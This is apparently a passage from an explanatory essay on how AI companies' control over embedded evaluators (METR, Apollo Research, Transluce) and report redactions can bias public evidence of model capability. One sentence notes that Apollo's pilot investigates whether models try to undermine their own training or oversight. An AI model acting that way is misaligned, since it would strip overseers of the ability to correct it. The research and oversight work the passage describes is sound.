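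Seeing internal scores doesn't settle how capable the models are. METR used Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index to measure how quickly the models were improving. Bot Mutiny reports that progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate when METR used Anthropic's models alone, but 1.4 times when it included other developers' models. METR suggested that the index might have understated the capability of Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than others do.

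OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, each with a more limited task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their own training or oversight. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the scope and quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

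Transluce's review comes closest to what a selection correction needs, because it covers tests that OpenAI may not have published. But the review is about alignment, and neither it nor METR's work at Anthropic was designed to compare published and withheld scores on ordinary benchmarks.

The companies can also remove information from the evaluators' reports, which creates another stage of selection. A Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), quotes Anthropic's terms. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

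Anthropic had broader redaction rights over METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), perhaps because that work began before the October announcement. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on redacted evidence. For the earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote private reports for the companies, which then approved what non-public information METR could disclose.

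METR based its conclusions on the full evidence, so redaction doesn't necessarily bias them, but outsiders can't check those conclusions or reuse the data. The public evidence may well be biased. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Signs of rapid progress seem more likely to contain such information than disappointing results do. The public evidence could therefore make progress look slower than it is, which is the opposite of the bias expected in a launch announcement.

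An evaluator could test a correction without publishing any individual withheld score, by reporting how many results the company withheld for each type of benchmark and how far the correction's predictions missed them on average. These figures would reveal little to competitors. The company and the evaluator should agree before the work starts that the company can't redact the figures, because otherwise it could see them first and block the embarrassing ones.
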